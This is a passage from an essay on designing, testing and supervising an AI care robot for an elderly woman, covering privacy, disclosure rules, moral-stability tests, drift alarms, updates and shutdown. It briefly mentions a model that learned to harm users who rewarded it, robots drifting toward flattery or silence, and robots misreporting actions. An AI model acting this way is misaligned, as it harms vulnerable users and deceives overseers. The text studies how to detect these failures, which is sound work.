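The robot serves Mrs Adler. Some people have authority over particular decisions, such as a doctor who prescribes her medicine or a person she has legally appointed to manage her money. That authority is limited to those decisions, so the person who manages her money has no right to read her conversations. Mrs Adler's daughter has a strong interest in how her mother is, but the relationship alone gives her no authority.

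The robot also affects people who have no authority over how Mrs Adler lives. The care worker can still object to false accusations and secret recordings. A visitor has not agreed to anything, so the robot should not build a profile of him or tell other people what he says.

A second resident is harder to accommodate because she may need care too. Misselhorn notes that a robot responsible for several people who need care could not attend to only one person's wellbeing, and suggests that this might be a reason to give each of them a robot. A Stretch 4 costs nearly $30,000, so few couples like the Marquises could buy two. Two robots would still need a way to decide whether to wake one partner when the other needs help.

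The people affected should help write the rules, but it is easy to leave someone out. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) reports on a focus group, run over two years, about a robot for dementia therapy in a care facility. Its members wanted the project to respect the autonomy of people with dementia and their proxies in deciding whether to take part and share data. A resident attended all four meetings, but the researchers could not include any relatives because of scheduling conflicts.

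### Combining their claims

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a program for combining the moral views of several parties. Each party supplies rules or claims beforehand, and the program turns them into arguments. In the paper's example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room and can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

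- The law: a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and the police should hear of illegal acts.
- The parents: they should hear of bad behaviour, and once they know, nobody should alert the police.
- The manufacturer: it should not report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- The teenager: smoking for medical reasons does not count as illegal.

The teenager's argument fails once the smoking is observed to be recreational. This leaves two consistent positions, one for calling the police and one against. The program compares the values behind them using a ranking that Liao and colleagues assume, which puts legality at the top. The home calls the police under one of their two comparison rules, and the positions tie under the other. Whoever supplies the ranking and picks the comparison rule therefore strongly influences the result.

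*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that resolves disagreements between parties without a fixed ranking of parties or values. The program first checks whether the parties' arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it pools everyone's rules, because one party's definition and another's duty can together lead to a conclusion that neither supports alone. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in that situation.

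With invented rules, this version can handle the fall that Mrs Adler wants to hide. She falls on Tuesday evening, gets back to her chair and argues that there is nothing to tell because she isn't hurt. If the robot sees that she can't put weight on her left foot, that observation defeats her argument.

Suppose instead that she walks normally but has hit her head. Her own rule is that her health stays private unless something serious happens. Her doctor's rule is that a blow to the head counts as serious for anyone who takes a blood thinner, as she does. Together, the two rules require the robot to get medical help, partly on her own authority.

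If Mrs Adler falls but is unhurt, her wish for privacy conflicts with her daughter's wish to know, and the robot needs a precedence rule to choose between them. The rule should favour Mrs Adler if the fall was harmless, but her daughter if Mrs Adler fainted while minding her grandson, because the child was also in danger. Liao, Pardo and colleagues mention a similar exception that allows breaking a client's confidentiality when the client is a threat to himself or others.

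The program can explain its advice by listing which arguments were defeated and by what, which would help a daughter who wants to know why nobody told her. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also lists keeping the parties separate as an advantage, because it makes the rules modular. When a new care worker arrives, the household can add her rules without rewriting the rest.

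However, the method is a formal design, and the parties have to foresee the situations that will arise. It can also fail to represent someone's views properly. In the 2018 example, the teenager's only argument is grouped with his parents' arguments under the family's rules, even though he disagrees with them. Mrs Adler, her daughter and the care worker would each need a separate set of rules.

### The hidden fall

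The daughter has good reasons to want to know if Mrs Adler falls. She may have to arrange help or be deciding whether to take a job in another city. But Mrs Adler may fear the news will restart an argument about care homes. The robot should therefore disclose only what the danger requires, to someone who can help. That person could be a nurse instead of the daughter.

| What has happened | What the robot does | What it tells others |
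|---|---|---|
| She gets up within minutes, has no pain and walks normally | Asks how she feels that evening and the next morning, and encourages her to tell her daughter | Nothing |
| She limps the next day, or this is her second fall in a month | Tells her that it will inform the agreed contact at noon tomorrow unless she does so first | That she fell, when, and that she is limping |
| She cannot get up, does not answer or has hit her head | Calls for help at once and tells her that it is doing so | Whatever the people coming to help need to know |

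The warning in the middle case lets Mrs Adler break the news herself. It also gives her a chance to correct the robot, for example if she is limping because of new shoes. If she objects only to her daughter finding out, the robot can offer to contact the nurse instead. The robot must not use the warning to bargain, for instance by offering to stay quiet if she does her exercises.

The household sets these thresholds in an agreement before installation, and that agreement should also cover a loss of capacity. If a doctor finds that Mrs Adler can no longer judge the risk of falling, the robot might report every fall to the agreed contact. Her daughter would still not be entitled to hear about Mrs Adler's conversations with the priest.

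### Announcing the rule on the first day

Mrs Adler should hear this rule before the robot starts work, so that she can change it or decline the robot. If she learned only after a fall that the robot makes reports, she might switch it off or stop mentioning her pain, and it would then have less information about her when she needed more help.

A dated, written rule also makes drift easier to detect, because an inspector can compare what the robot did after each fall with what it had announced it would do. If it has gradually begun to wait longer because Mrs Adler thanks it for keeping quiet, the comparison will reveal the longer waits.

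The daughter benefits too, because she knows what the robot's silence means. If she hears nothing, the robot has noticed no serious fall, though there may have been minor ones. If she asks directly, the robot can reply, "Your mother and I agreed that she gives you news about her health, except when she needs help." It has to give the same answer on days when nothing has happened, because if it gave that answer only after a fall, the daughter could infer that her mother had fallen.

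Someone with a failing memory may forget the rule within a week. The robot should repeat it periodically, and the household can put a copy on the wall, as the Marquises did with Brian's protocol.

### When the user wants to watch someone else

A man might set up a robot in the home he shares with his wife and ask it to tell him whom she phones and when she goes out. If the robot complied, it would help him control her, even if he says he is worried about her safety and his value profile gives safety a high weight. That profile describes how he wants the robot to treat him, and it doesn't show that she has consented to being monitored.

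Fixed limits should prevent the robot from secretly monitoring another adult, passing on their private conversations or locking them in. Because the person who installs a device often controls its settings and records, the robot should keep each resident's conversations separate, and a wife should be able to pause its recording of her without her husband's permission. If she asks it how to reach a helpline, the request must not appear in a log he can read.

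If the wife has dementia and sometimes leaves the house at night, some monitoring may protect her. An alert when the front door opens at night reveals little else about her. She may have agreed to it while she was still able to consent, and someone outside the home can check from time to time whether it is still needed. A list of her phone calls would not help stop her leaving at night, so her illness does not justify keeping one.

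Mrs Adler could similarly ask the robot to film her care worker secretly. The robot should refuse, but it could suggest locking up her jewellery or, if local law allows, help her ask the care agency about a visible camera that the worker knows about.

Manufacturers cannot rely on their customers to reject a device that reports its user's every violation of the law. Liao, Pardo and colleagues ask who would want to buy one, but a relative who buys a robot to keep watch on somebody else might want that feature.

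## Testing whether moral behaviour holds as shared history grows

A year after it arrives, Mrs Adler's robot should still respond to a fall as the household agreed on the first day. A standard safety test cannot confirm this, because it examines a robot with no memories. An assessor has to give the robot a history and then test it again. Researchers have developed methods for this on text systems, some of which could also use software tools, so the procedure below adapts those methods to a home robot.

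### A test procedure

1. Write a set of moral cases. Each states the facts, the actions open to the robot and the acceptable answers. In one case a heart tablet is due, and in another the daughter asks whether her mother has fallen.
2. Write several user profiles that differ in values and circumstances.
3. Give each user a simulated history, and save a copy of the robot's memory after one day, one month and one year. Keep a copy with no history for comparison.
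4. Run every case with every profile and every saved copy, several times each. Restore the copy before each run, so that one test cannot affect the next.
5. Compare what the robot says and does with what it said and did without a history.

With 60 cases, five profiles, four copies of the memory and five repeats, this makes 6,000 runs.

The robot should go through the history one day at a time and write its own notes. Mao and colleagues point out that memory benchmarks usually supply notes written in advance, which would not reveal a robot's tendency to turn complaints into facts. The test cases should be new, and some should be hidden from the developer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training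 data.

Asking a model the same question more than once shows how much its answers vary by chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a web forum. When a question was repeated unchanged, the verdict changed in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts, so chance could account for most of these changes. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, which is more than chance can explain.

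The instructions affected the verdicts even more. The researchers compared three versions, which differed in where the instructions appeared, whether the explanation came before the verdict, and whether the model could answer freely. Verdicts matched across all three in only 35.7% of cases. An assessor should therefore keep the robot's normal instructions and let it respond as it would at home, because its answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire may differ.

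### Invariance and sensitivity

An invariance test uses a history that has no bearing on the case, so the robot's answer must not change. A year of conversations about gardening should make no difference to whether the robot reminds Mrs Adler about her heart tablet. Some histories should also push the robot towards a different answer, such as a year in which she thanked it every time it kept quiet about a dose. Hu and colleagues similarly use questions that look related to a user's interests but are not about them.

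In a sensitivity test, something relevant differs, so the answer should change. If Mrs Adler's doctor has stopped the tablet, the reminders should stop too. The relevant difference can also be in the patient's values. In the mild antibiotic case, where the threshold is 0.4, the robot should accept the refusal of a patient whose weight on autonomy is 0.5 and try again with one whose weight is 0.3. *HorizonBench* (2026) offers a model for testing changes over time. It simulates six-month timelines in which a life event replaces an established preference.

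Each test compares a pair of runs that differ only in the history or in the relevant fact. The scores are:

Invariance = pairs in which the answer stays the same ÷ all invariance pairs

Sensitivity = pairs in which both answers are right ÷ all sensitivity pairs

An "answer" here includes the robot's action as well as its words. The sensitivity score requires both answers to be right because a robot that picked at random between two options would change its answer half the time but get both right only about a quarter of the time.

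Here are invented results for three robots, with 100 pairs behind each figure:

| Robot | Invariance, one day | Invariance, one month | Invariance, one year | Sensitivity, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never adapts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B, which learns from approval | 98% | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| C, which adapts within limits | 98% | 97% | 96% | 85% |

Robot A has perfect invariance because it ignores everything it learns about its owner. It would go on reminding Mrs Adler about a tablet that her doctor had stopped. If manufacturers published only the invariance score, the least useful robot would rank first. Robot B has the best sensitivity, but after a year it changes 30 answers in 100 for no good reason, and a one-day test would not have distinguished it from C. Averaging B's two one-year scores gives a respectable 80%, which hides its poor invariance, so an assessor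 should set a minimum for each score instead of combining them. C's slight decline over the year could easily be due to chance.

A robot that always gave the same wrong answer would pass every invariance test, so someone also has to check whether the answers are right. If the robot breaks a fixed limit, that should count as a failure even if it would have done the same without a shared history.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) also kept two scores for 15 models that answered a moral questionnaire while playing different characters. The models differed more than tenfold in how steady their answers were within one character, but by a factor of 1.6 at most in how far their answers shifted between characters. One score is therefore a poor guide to the other. A shift between characters may not be appropriate,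 so a sensitivity test has to specify the right answers.

### How stable are current models?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated chat. Software measured how similar in meaning the lists were. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical.

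To check this measure, the researchers compared lists for unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model, and used these scores as a floor. They also tested a much weaker model, which scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures. However, a score above the floor shows only that two answers to the same case were more alike than answers to different cases. The distractions also often changed the number of features a model listed, and the researchers cannot rule out that some of these changes were moral ones. The unrelated chats were short, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave after a year with one person.

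Other studies are less reassuring. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before cases with a clearly better option. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by over 30% on average in the worst-affected model, a small Llama model. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in several tests. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), found that several models were significantly worse than people at picking out moral features among irrelevant details.

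Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three smaller open models to reason within one ethical theory and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. Each scenario yielded only three comparisons per model, and some of the contradictions may have been reasonable because the reworded questions raised slightly different moral tensions. Still, the worst results in these studies come from small models, so a manufacturer that runs a small model inside the robot to save money or protect privacy cannot rely on results from large ones.

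### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. If Mrs Adler's robot has 20 morally relevant interactions a day, or 600 a month, that rate means six failures a month. To limit failures to one a year, the assessor has to bound the rate at 1 in 7,300, which takes 3 × 7,300 = 21,900 clean runs. If one of the runs fails, the number needed rises to about 34,600. Even with a limit of one failure per robot a year, a company with 10,000 robots in use could face 10,000 failures a year.

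Published tests are often far smaller. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that models from five families gave the same verdict on 90% to 100% of paraphrased cases. These figures come from ten pairs of cases, with a reported margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Under the exact formula, a model that passed all ten could still fail 26% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but the 6,000 runs in the procedure above are not, because they come from only 60 cases. Suppose every case gives the robot a chance to break a fixed limit and it never does. Counting all the runs gives a bound of 0.05%, or about one failure every three months. If the outcome depended only on the case, and not on the profile or history, there would be only 60 independent trials, and the bound would be 5%, or 30 failures a month.

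The effective number of independent runs probably lies between 60, the number of cases, and 6,000, the total number of runs. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 runs per case and a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 runs count as about 550 independent runs, so a test with no failures can't rule out a rate of just over three failures a month. The assessor can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so adding cases is more useful than adding repeats.

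Shaw and colleagues allowed for dependence by treating each scenario as a separate source of variation in their statistics. They also recorded the probability a model gave each option, not just its choice. An assessor who can see these probabilities could notice that a year of history had brought the robot close to failing, even if it still passed.

The test cases may also differ from situations in the home. Mrs Adler mumbles, breaks off and asks about two things at once, whereas a written case usually presents one clear problem. If the developer repairs each failure and reruns the same cases, the robot will eventually pass them all, even if it still fails on similar ones. A set of deliberately hard cases, on the other hand, may exaggerate how often the robot would fail in a normal week. Assessors should therefore report results for each type of case and use new cases for the final count.

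### Simulating a year with one person

Nobody wants to wait a year for each test, so the history has to come from somewhere else.

| Source | Advantage | Where it departs from life |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dialogues | The assessor controls exactly what the history contains | A model writes both sides, and the person never reacts to this robot |
| Simulated users | The "person" responds to what the robot does | The simulated person is too cooperative and may never change |
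| Replayed logs from real homes | Real speech, moods and interruptions | The recorded person was responding to a different robot |

Synthetic dialogues suit invariance tests because the assessor can add one theme and keep everything else the same, as Guo and colleagues did with conversations about illness or money trouble. But such histories may not resemble a person's real conversations with a robot. Hu and colleagues, for example, adapted conversations between two people by treating one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. People tell a friend different things from what they tell a robot, and a friend answers differently than a robot would.

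A simulated user is a language model that plays the person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of the messages from people.

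*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real dialogues with simulated ones on the same tasks and finds a similar pattern. The simulated users praised the chatbot more and disclosed more about their supposed lives. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing a user wrote between 309 and 2,102.

These differences could bias a companion robot's test in either direction. A simulated Mrs Adler may politely explain why she doesn't want a reminder, where the real one would sigh and turn up the radio. If the robot learns from signs of irritation, the test will underestimate how far it drifts. But extra disclosure gives the memory system more material than it would have at home, so the test may overestimate the harm caused by memories.

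Revising a simulator's instructions does not necessarily make it more like a person. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve someone over a long period, relies on people to write its 56 users' profiles and preferences because language models alone did not produce good enough ones.

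*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and calls simulated users an effective, low-cost substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues also consider them useful for broad comparisons, but recommend that people then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For a companion robot, this check could be a month-long trial in the homes of a few dozen volunteers. If the results differ from those of the simulated month, the assessor has little reason to trust the simulated year. Even if they agree, the remaining eleven months will have been tested only in simulation.

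Mrs Adler's simulated year should also include a bereavement, a stay in hospital and a new care worker. *LifeSim* (2026), which simulates a user's life over long periods, notes that most benchmarks consist of single instructions or conversations within one scenario. The simulation should let Mrs Adler change in response to the robot. If her character is fixed, the test cannot show whether the robot causes her to lose the habit of reading her own post.

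Replayed logs avoid artificial speech but raise the problem of consent. Mrs Adler can consent only to the use of her own words, so the developer must also ask her care worker and any visitors, or remove what they said. Logs also show only how she responded to what the original robot did. If it gave a reminder and she snapped at it, nobody knows what she would have said if it had kept quiet. Logs are therefore better for building up the robot's memory than for testing its next decision.

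### Who judges the answers

A simple program that reads the robot's records is often the most dependable way to test fixed limits, such as whether the robot called for help or sent the daughter a message. Such checks work badly for anything broader. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, people rated 70.6% of the runs that failed an automatic check as successful, and 33% of the runs that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

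Language models can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but Kilov and colleagues (2026) say that using them to judge moral sensitivity is like having students "mark each other's homework". The judge needs the same ability that the test is meant to measure. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 also rated conversation quality more generously than people did.

Mao and colleagues sensibly used a judge model from a different family from the systems under test and hid which system had written each answer. They also compared the judge's scores with human ratings on 50 tasks. On a five-point scale, the two were within one point of each other for 88% of answers. However, a score of 3 or more counted as a failure, so a one-point difference could turn a pass into a failure. A manufacturer that uses a model as a judge should report how often the model's pass-or-fail verdicts differ from people's.

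People also disagree with one another. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 replies into five categories of blame, the two people agreed on 66.1% of them. When the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7%. Human judges of Mrs Adler's robot should get narrow questions, such as whether it told the daughter that no fall had happened.

Some disagreement is about morality itself, so a panel of older people, relatives and care workers could rate each case before the test. A case has one right answer if nearly everyone on the panel agrees. If the panel is divided, for example over how long the robot should keep a minor fall private, the assessor can accept any answer that a substantial part of the panel defends. The robot must still give the same answer when only irrelevant history has changed, because its owner needs to know what to expect. Assessors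 should report contested cases separately, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were least stable where the moral question was ambiguous.

In contested cases the judges can also examine the robot's reasons. The scoring guide for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, covers whether a response identifies the main considerations and the conflicts between them and avoids unwarranted assumptions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) warns that ambiguous wording and a guide with too few considerations can produce score differences unrelated to the model's ability. Using language models as the panel to save money would be risky. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models playing different kinds of people mostly failed to reproduce how human groups disagree, including about the driverless-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine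 experiment.

### Saying the right thing and doing it

Kilov and colleagues caution that a model's performance on written cases does not establish moral competence in practice. Shaw and colleagues cite research showing a gap between the values language models state and the values their actions express. A robot's body adds more ways to fail. The robot may say that it has called the nurse when the call did not go through, or give a well-worded reminder that Mrs Adler may not hear because her hearing aid is on the bedside table. It also has to notice that she has fallen, a fact that a written case would supply.

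The assessor should therefore repeat some of the cases with the complete robot in a furnished test flat. Two actors play Mrs Adler and her daughter, and the robot starts with a year of simulated memories. Mrs Adler might lower herself to the floor, get up and limp, while her daughter rings to ask how she is. The assessor then compares the robot's speech, movements and messages with its answers in the text version. The robot fails if it promises to warn Mrs Adler before telling anyone but sends a message before warning her, even if it explains itself well.

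These tests are slow. At ten minutes each, 21,900 runs would take one robot 152 days of continuous running, while 300 would take 50 hours. But even if the robot passes all 300, it could still fail to do what it said 1% of the time, and additional text runs cannot reduce that figure. Actors also cannot safely stage a stroke or an overdose, so the assessor has to use dummies and placebo tablets for the most dangerous situations, and the robot may recognise that these are not real.

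## Supervising, updating and withdrawing a robot in the home

Tests before sale only simulate years of use, so even if the robot passes them all, somebody has to keep checking it in Mrs Adler's flat. Andriella and colleagues divide this work between the robot and the people around it. The robot can check its own model of her, for example by detecting that her recent behaviour contradicts an old inference. People have to look for faults the robot cannot detect in itself, such as an entrenched bias. The routine described here is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

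### A routine for the years after sale

The robot keeps a dated log of every change to the value profile, with the evidence for it. Mrs Adler's log for her weight on autonomy might look like this:

| Date | Weight | Evidence | Confirmed with her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 0.36 | Her answers to the opening scenarios | Yes |
| 9 March | 0.36 → 0.39 | Sharp replies to reminders on three mornings | No |
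| 2 May | 0.39 → 0.41 | She said she wants to choose her own walking days | Yes |

A reader can see that the March entry is weak, and a care worker who remembers Mrs Adler's toothache that week can explain it.

Some kinds of drift do not appear in the log, because stored notes or a new language model can change the robot's conduct while the weights stay the same. Once a month, the robot should therefore also answer about 20 fixed cases from the set its assessors used before sale. It answers using a copy of its current memory, and software compares these answers with the ones the household accepted at installation.

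Every three months, someone Mrs Adler has chosen goes through the profile with her. Few people can say whether a value of 0.41 is right, so the reviewer asks about decisions: "If you miss the heart tablet, the robot mentions it twice and then rings the nurse. Is that still what you want?" An hour per quarter for each of the 900 or so ElliQs in New York State would take 3,600 staff hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs.

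### An alarm rule in numbers

Between reviews, an alarm can warn the reviewer that a weight has moved too far or too fast. Suppose the robot makes a new estimate each month of the weight Mrs Adler gives to autonomy. The true weight is 0.36, but good and bad days scatter the estimates around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The alarm goes off when an estimate is more than a set distance from 0.36, the value she last confirmed.

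Now suppose that a fault pushes the estimates up by 0.01 a month. By the fourth month they centre on 0.40, the threshold at which the robot stops trying to change her mind about the milder antibiotic. If the scatter follows a normal distribution and is independent from month to month, three possible limits perform as follows:

| Limit | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average time to detect the drift | Chance of detecting it by month four |
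|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.8 a year | 2.0 months | 99% |
| 0.04 | One every 22 months | 3.6 months | 73% |
| 0.06 | One every 31 years | 5.5 months | 24% |

The widest limit almost never raises a false alarm, but it usually detects the drift only after the robot's behaviour has changed. The narrowest catches nearly all drift, but a reviewer who gets four false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously. A robot also tracks several values, and with six of them the middle limit would produce about three false alarms a year in each home. That is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a question to Mrs Adler, but too many if each one requires a visit.

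More independent evidence would improve both figures. With four times as much each month, the scatter would halve to 0.01. A limit of 0.03 would then detect 93% of such drifts by month four, with one false alarm every 31 years. However, Mrs Adler would have to answer more questions.

The alarm must compare each estimate with the last value she confirmed. If it used the previous month's estimate, a drift of 0.01 a month would hardly ever set it off. Comparing with the previous month still helps to catch sudden jumps, such as when a visitor answers the robot's questions for her. With the original scatter, a limit of 0.08 on the monthly change would give one false alarm in about 18 years. After a jump that large, the robot should immediately stop learning until someone has talked to her.

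### Override, pause and rollback

Mrs Adler can override any single decision at any time, though she cannot make the robot break a fixed limit. A care worker in the room can stop it moving or talking. Her daughter, in another city, can do so only if the household agreement allows it. The log should record each override, but the robot should not treat an override as evidence about Mrs Adler's values until it has asked her about it.

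A pause stops the robot from learning while its reminders and fall alerts continue. Because a pause does little harm, the reviewer and the manufacturer can be allowed to start one, as well as Mrs Adler. The pause should expire after a month or so unless someone renews it, since a frozen profile slowly becomes outdated.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, needs tighter control. The manufacturer may return to an earlier version of its own software, but only Mrs Adler should be able to restore an old value profile. If she can no longer make that decision, the person named in the household agreement makes it for her.

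The robot should restore only the weights from a backup, keep current medical facts and apply her deletions to the backups too. Restoring all of January's copy would bring back notes she has since deleted and list a tablet that her doctor stopped in March.

Restoring only the weights can still wrong Mrs Adler. Suppose that after a bad fall in spring, she decides that she cares more about safety, and her weight on autonomy drops from 0.36 to 0.30. The alarm correctly goes off. If the manufacturer's software then restored January's profile, the robot would go back to leaving her alone when she now wants help, and she would have to argue with it about her own values. An alarm should therefore lead to a pause and a conversation with her before any rollback.

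The log also allows a more precise repair. In the example above, removing only the toothache entry lowers the weight from 0.41 to 0.38 and keeps what Mrs Adler said about her walks.

### What the log reveals about her

A log that records the reason for every change also records Mrs Adler's ailments, moods and quarrels. Full transcripts would let a reviewer check every inference, but they would compromise her privacy and that of everyone who visits her. In *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications*, a paper on software assistants with long-term memory, Lee (2024) recommends letting users edit or delete their data and discusses storing it locally. In *Beyond Tasks*, a proposal for robot pets, Menik and Jayalath (2026) also raise the question of what such a robot should sense in the first place.

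A robot said to keep data "on the device" may still send some of it elsewhere, so a buyer needs to ask about each kind of data separately. The developers of Moxie, a companion robot for children, wrote in *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) that raw video never left the robot. But according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, data derived from the images did leave it, and recordings of the child's voice went to Google's cloud for transcription.

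Mrs Adler's robot could keep an encrypted log and delete the underlying conversations after 30 days, unless she asks it to keep one. The manufacturer would receive only the number of alarms and the results of the monthly cases. After 30 days, nobody could check whether a log entry summarised a conversation fairly, so each entry needs the same attribution as the robot's other notes. Because the log is stored on the robot, it would also be lost if the robot broke or was stolen. An encrypted backup would prevent this, provided that Mrs Adler and one person she trusts hold the key.

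### When an update changes the robot overnight

A new language model can change the robot's decisions even if the profile stays the same. For example, with a weight of 0.45 on autonomy, the robot accepts Mrs Adler's refusal of the milder antibiotic only if it judges that she understands the consequences. If the robot doubted this with the old model but does not with the new one, it stops trying to persuade her after the update. One of the two judgements is wrong, but the log shows no change.

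Before an update, the manufacturer should therefore run the old and new models on the same cases with the same stored profile and notes. This can happen on the robot overnight or in an encrypted session, so that Mrs Adler's memories do not end up in a test laboratory. The 20 monthly cases are too few, because a model that fails 5% of the time would pass them all more than a third of the time. The new model can also run beside the old one for a week without controlling the robot, while software counts how often the two would have acted differently. This roughly doubles the computing required, and it cannot show how Mrs Adler would have reacted to the new model.

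A staged release reaches a few homes first, but the group has to be large enough to expose rare faults. Suppose the new model causes one missed call for help per 500 robot-weeks. A two-week trial in 100 homes would have only about a one in three chance of revealing the fault. A 95% chance requires 1,500 robot-weeks, such as 500 homes for three weeks. Small groups may also include too few vulnerable people. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to harm only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. At that rate, a group of 100 homes would include about two such people.

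Mrs Adler should hear a week before the update, in plain words, what will change and what will stay the same. Security fixes cannot wait, but she should be able to postpone a new model for a month. The manufacturer also has to keep the old model available in case it needs to reverse the update. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because it controlled the earlier version. A robot maker that rents its model from another company needs a contract that guarantees continued access to the earlier version.

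### How Moxie's maker closed

Sometimes the company closes instead. The children's robot Moxie cost $800, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. It needed a constant connection to its maker's servers to tell stories, ask questions and learn about its owner. In December 2024, Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* reported that the maker, Embodied, was closing and that some parents' videos of breaking the news to their children had gone viral.

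Embodied explained in its *Closing FAQs* that an investor had pulled out at the last minute. It expected the service to end "within days" but could give no date. It offered no refunds, though it hoped to prioritise customers from the previous 30 days if someone bought the company or its assets. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but said that if another company took over, that company would receive the data and decide how to use it.

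Embodied also told customers that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. It later released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot without the company's servers. To use it, families had to install an update before the servers shut down, by 30 January at the latest, according to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*. The company had no support staff left and directed people with questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. A local version was evidently possible, but it would have been far more useful if Embodied had built and tested it while it still had employees.

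Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of distressed children and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also named parents, developers, marketers and government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. Some wanted basic functions that work offline, while opponents of requiring the service to continue cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. Because the researchers chose clips that showed distress, the study is better evidence of views on responsibility than of how most children coped.

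*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's announcements and users' online reactions. It concludes that without a planned ending, the emotional and technical work fell to parents. It also notes that companies often design a robot's first days carefully to create a bond, but give much less attention to its last days.

### Retiring Mrs Adler's robot

Adults can grieve for a robot too, although reactions vary. When Hung and colleagues removed video-call robots from Canadian care homes, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left." Another did not mind, because he could still phone his family. These robots did not learn about their users, but the two reactions suggest that replacing what a robot did can soften the loss.

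Planning for the robot's withdrawal should therefore begin at purchase. The contract could guarantee 90 days' notice and require the manufacturer to set aside enough money to run its servers for that long. Medication reminders and calls for help should keep working without those servers. Once the shutdown date is known, Mrs Adler's carers can move one task at a time to a person or a simpler device, while the robot talks less each week. The robot should not beg or act out its own death. One participant in Yang and colleagues' survey was appalled that Moxie seemed to act out its death. If Mrs Adler has dementia, each announcement could upset her all over again, so someone who knows her should decide how much to say.

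She may also want to keep the robot's body. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it. The manufacturer can let her keep it after disabling its cameras, microphones and network connection.

She should decide whether to delete the memories, keep a copy or move them to another robot. Facts and explicit wishes, such as a penicillin allergy or a refusal to share data with a hospital, can move in readable form. The weights should not move automatically, because another robot may score the same situation differently, so a weight of 0.38 could lead to different behaviour. Going through the scenarios again is safer. If another company buys the manufacturer, it should need her fresh consent before it gets anything.

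The robot's next owner must not inherit Mrs Adler's profile. Otherwise the robot might not remind a man who relies on reminders, because she asked it to stay silent, and it could mention her private affairs to him. A factory reset should erase the profile, notes and backups. The refurbisher can then run the fixed cases and check that the robot answers like one with no history. The reset does not remove what a shared language model may have learned from her conversations, which is a good reason not to train one on them without her consent.

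### What the law requires

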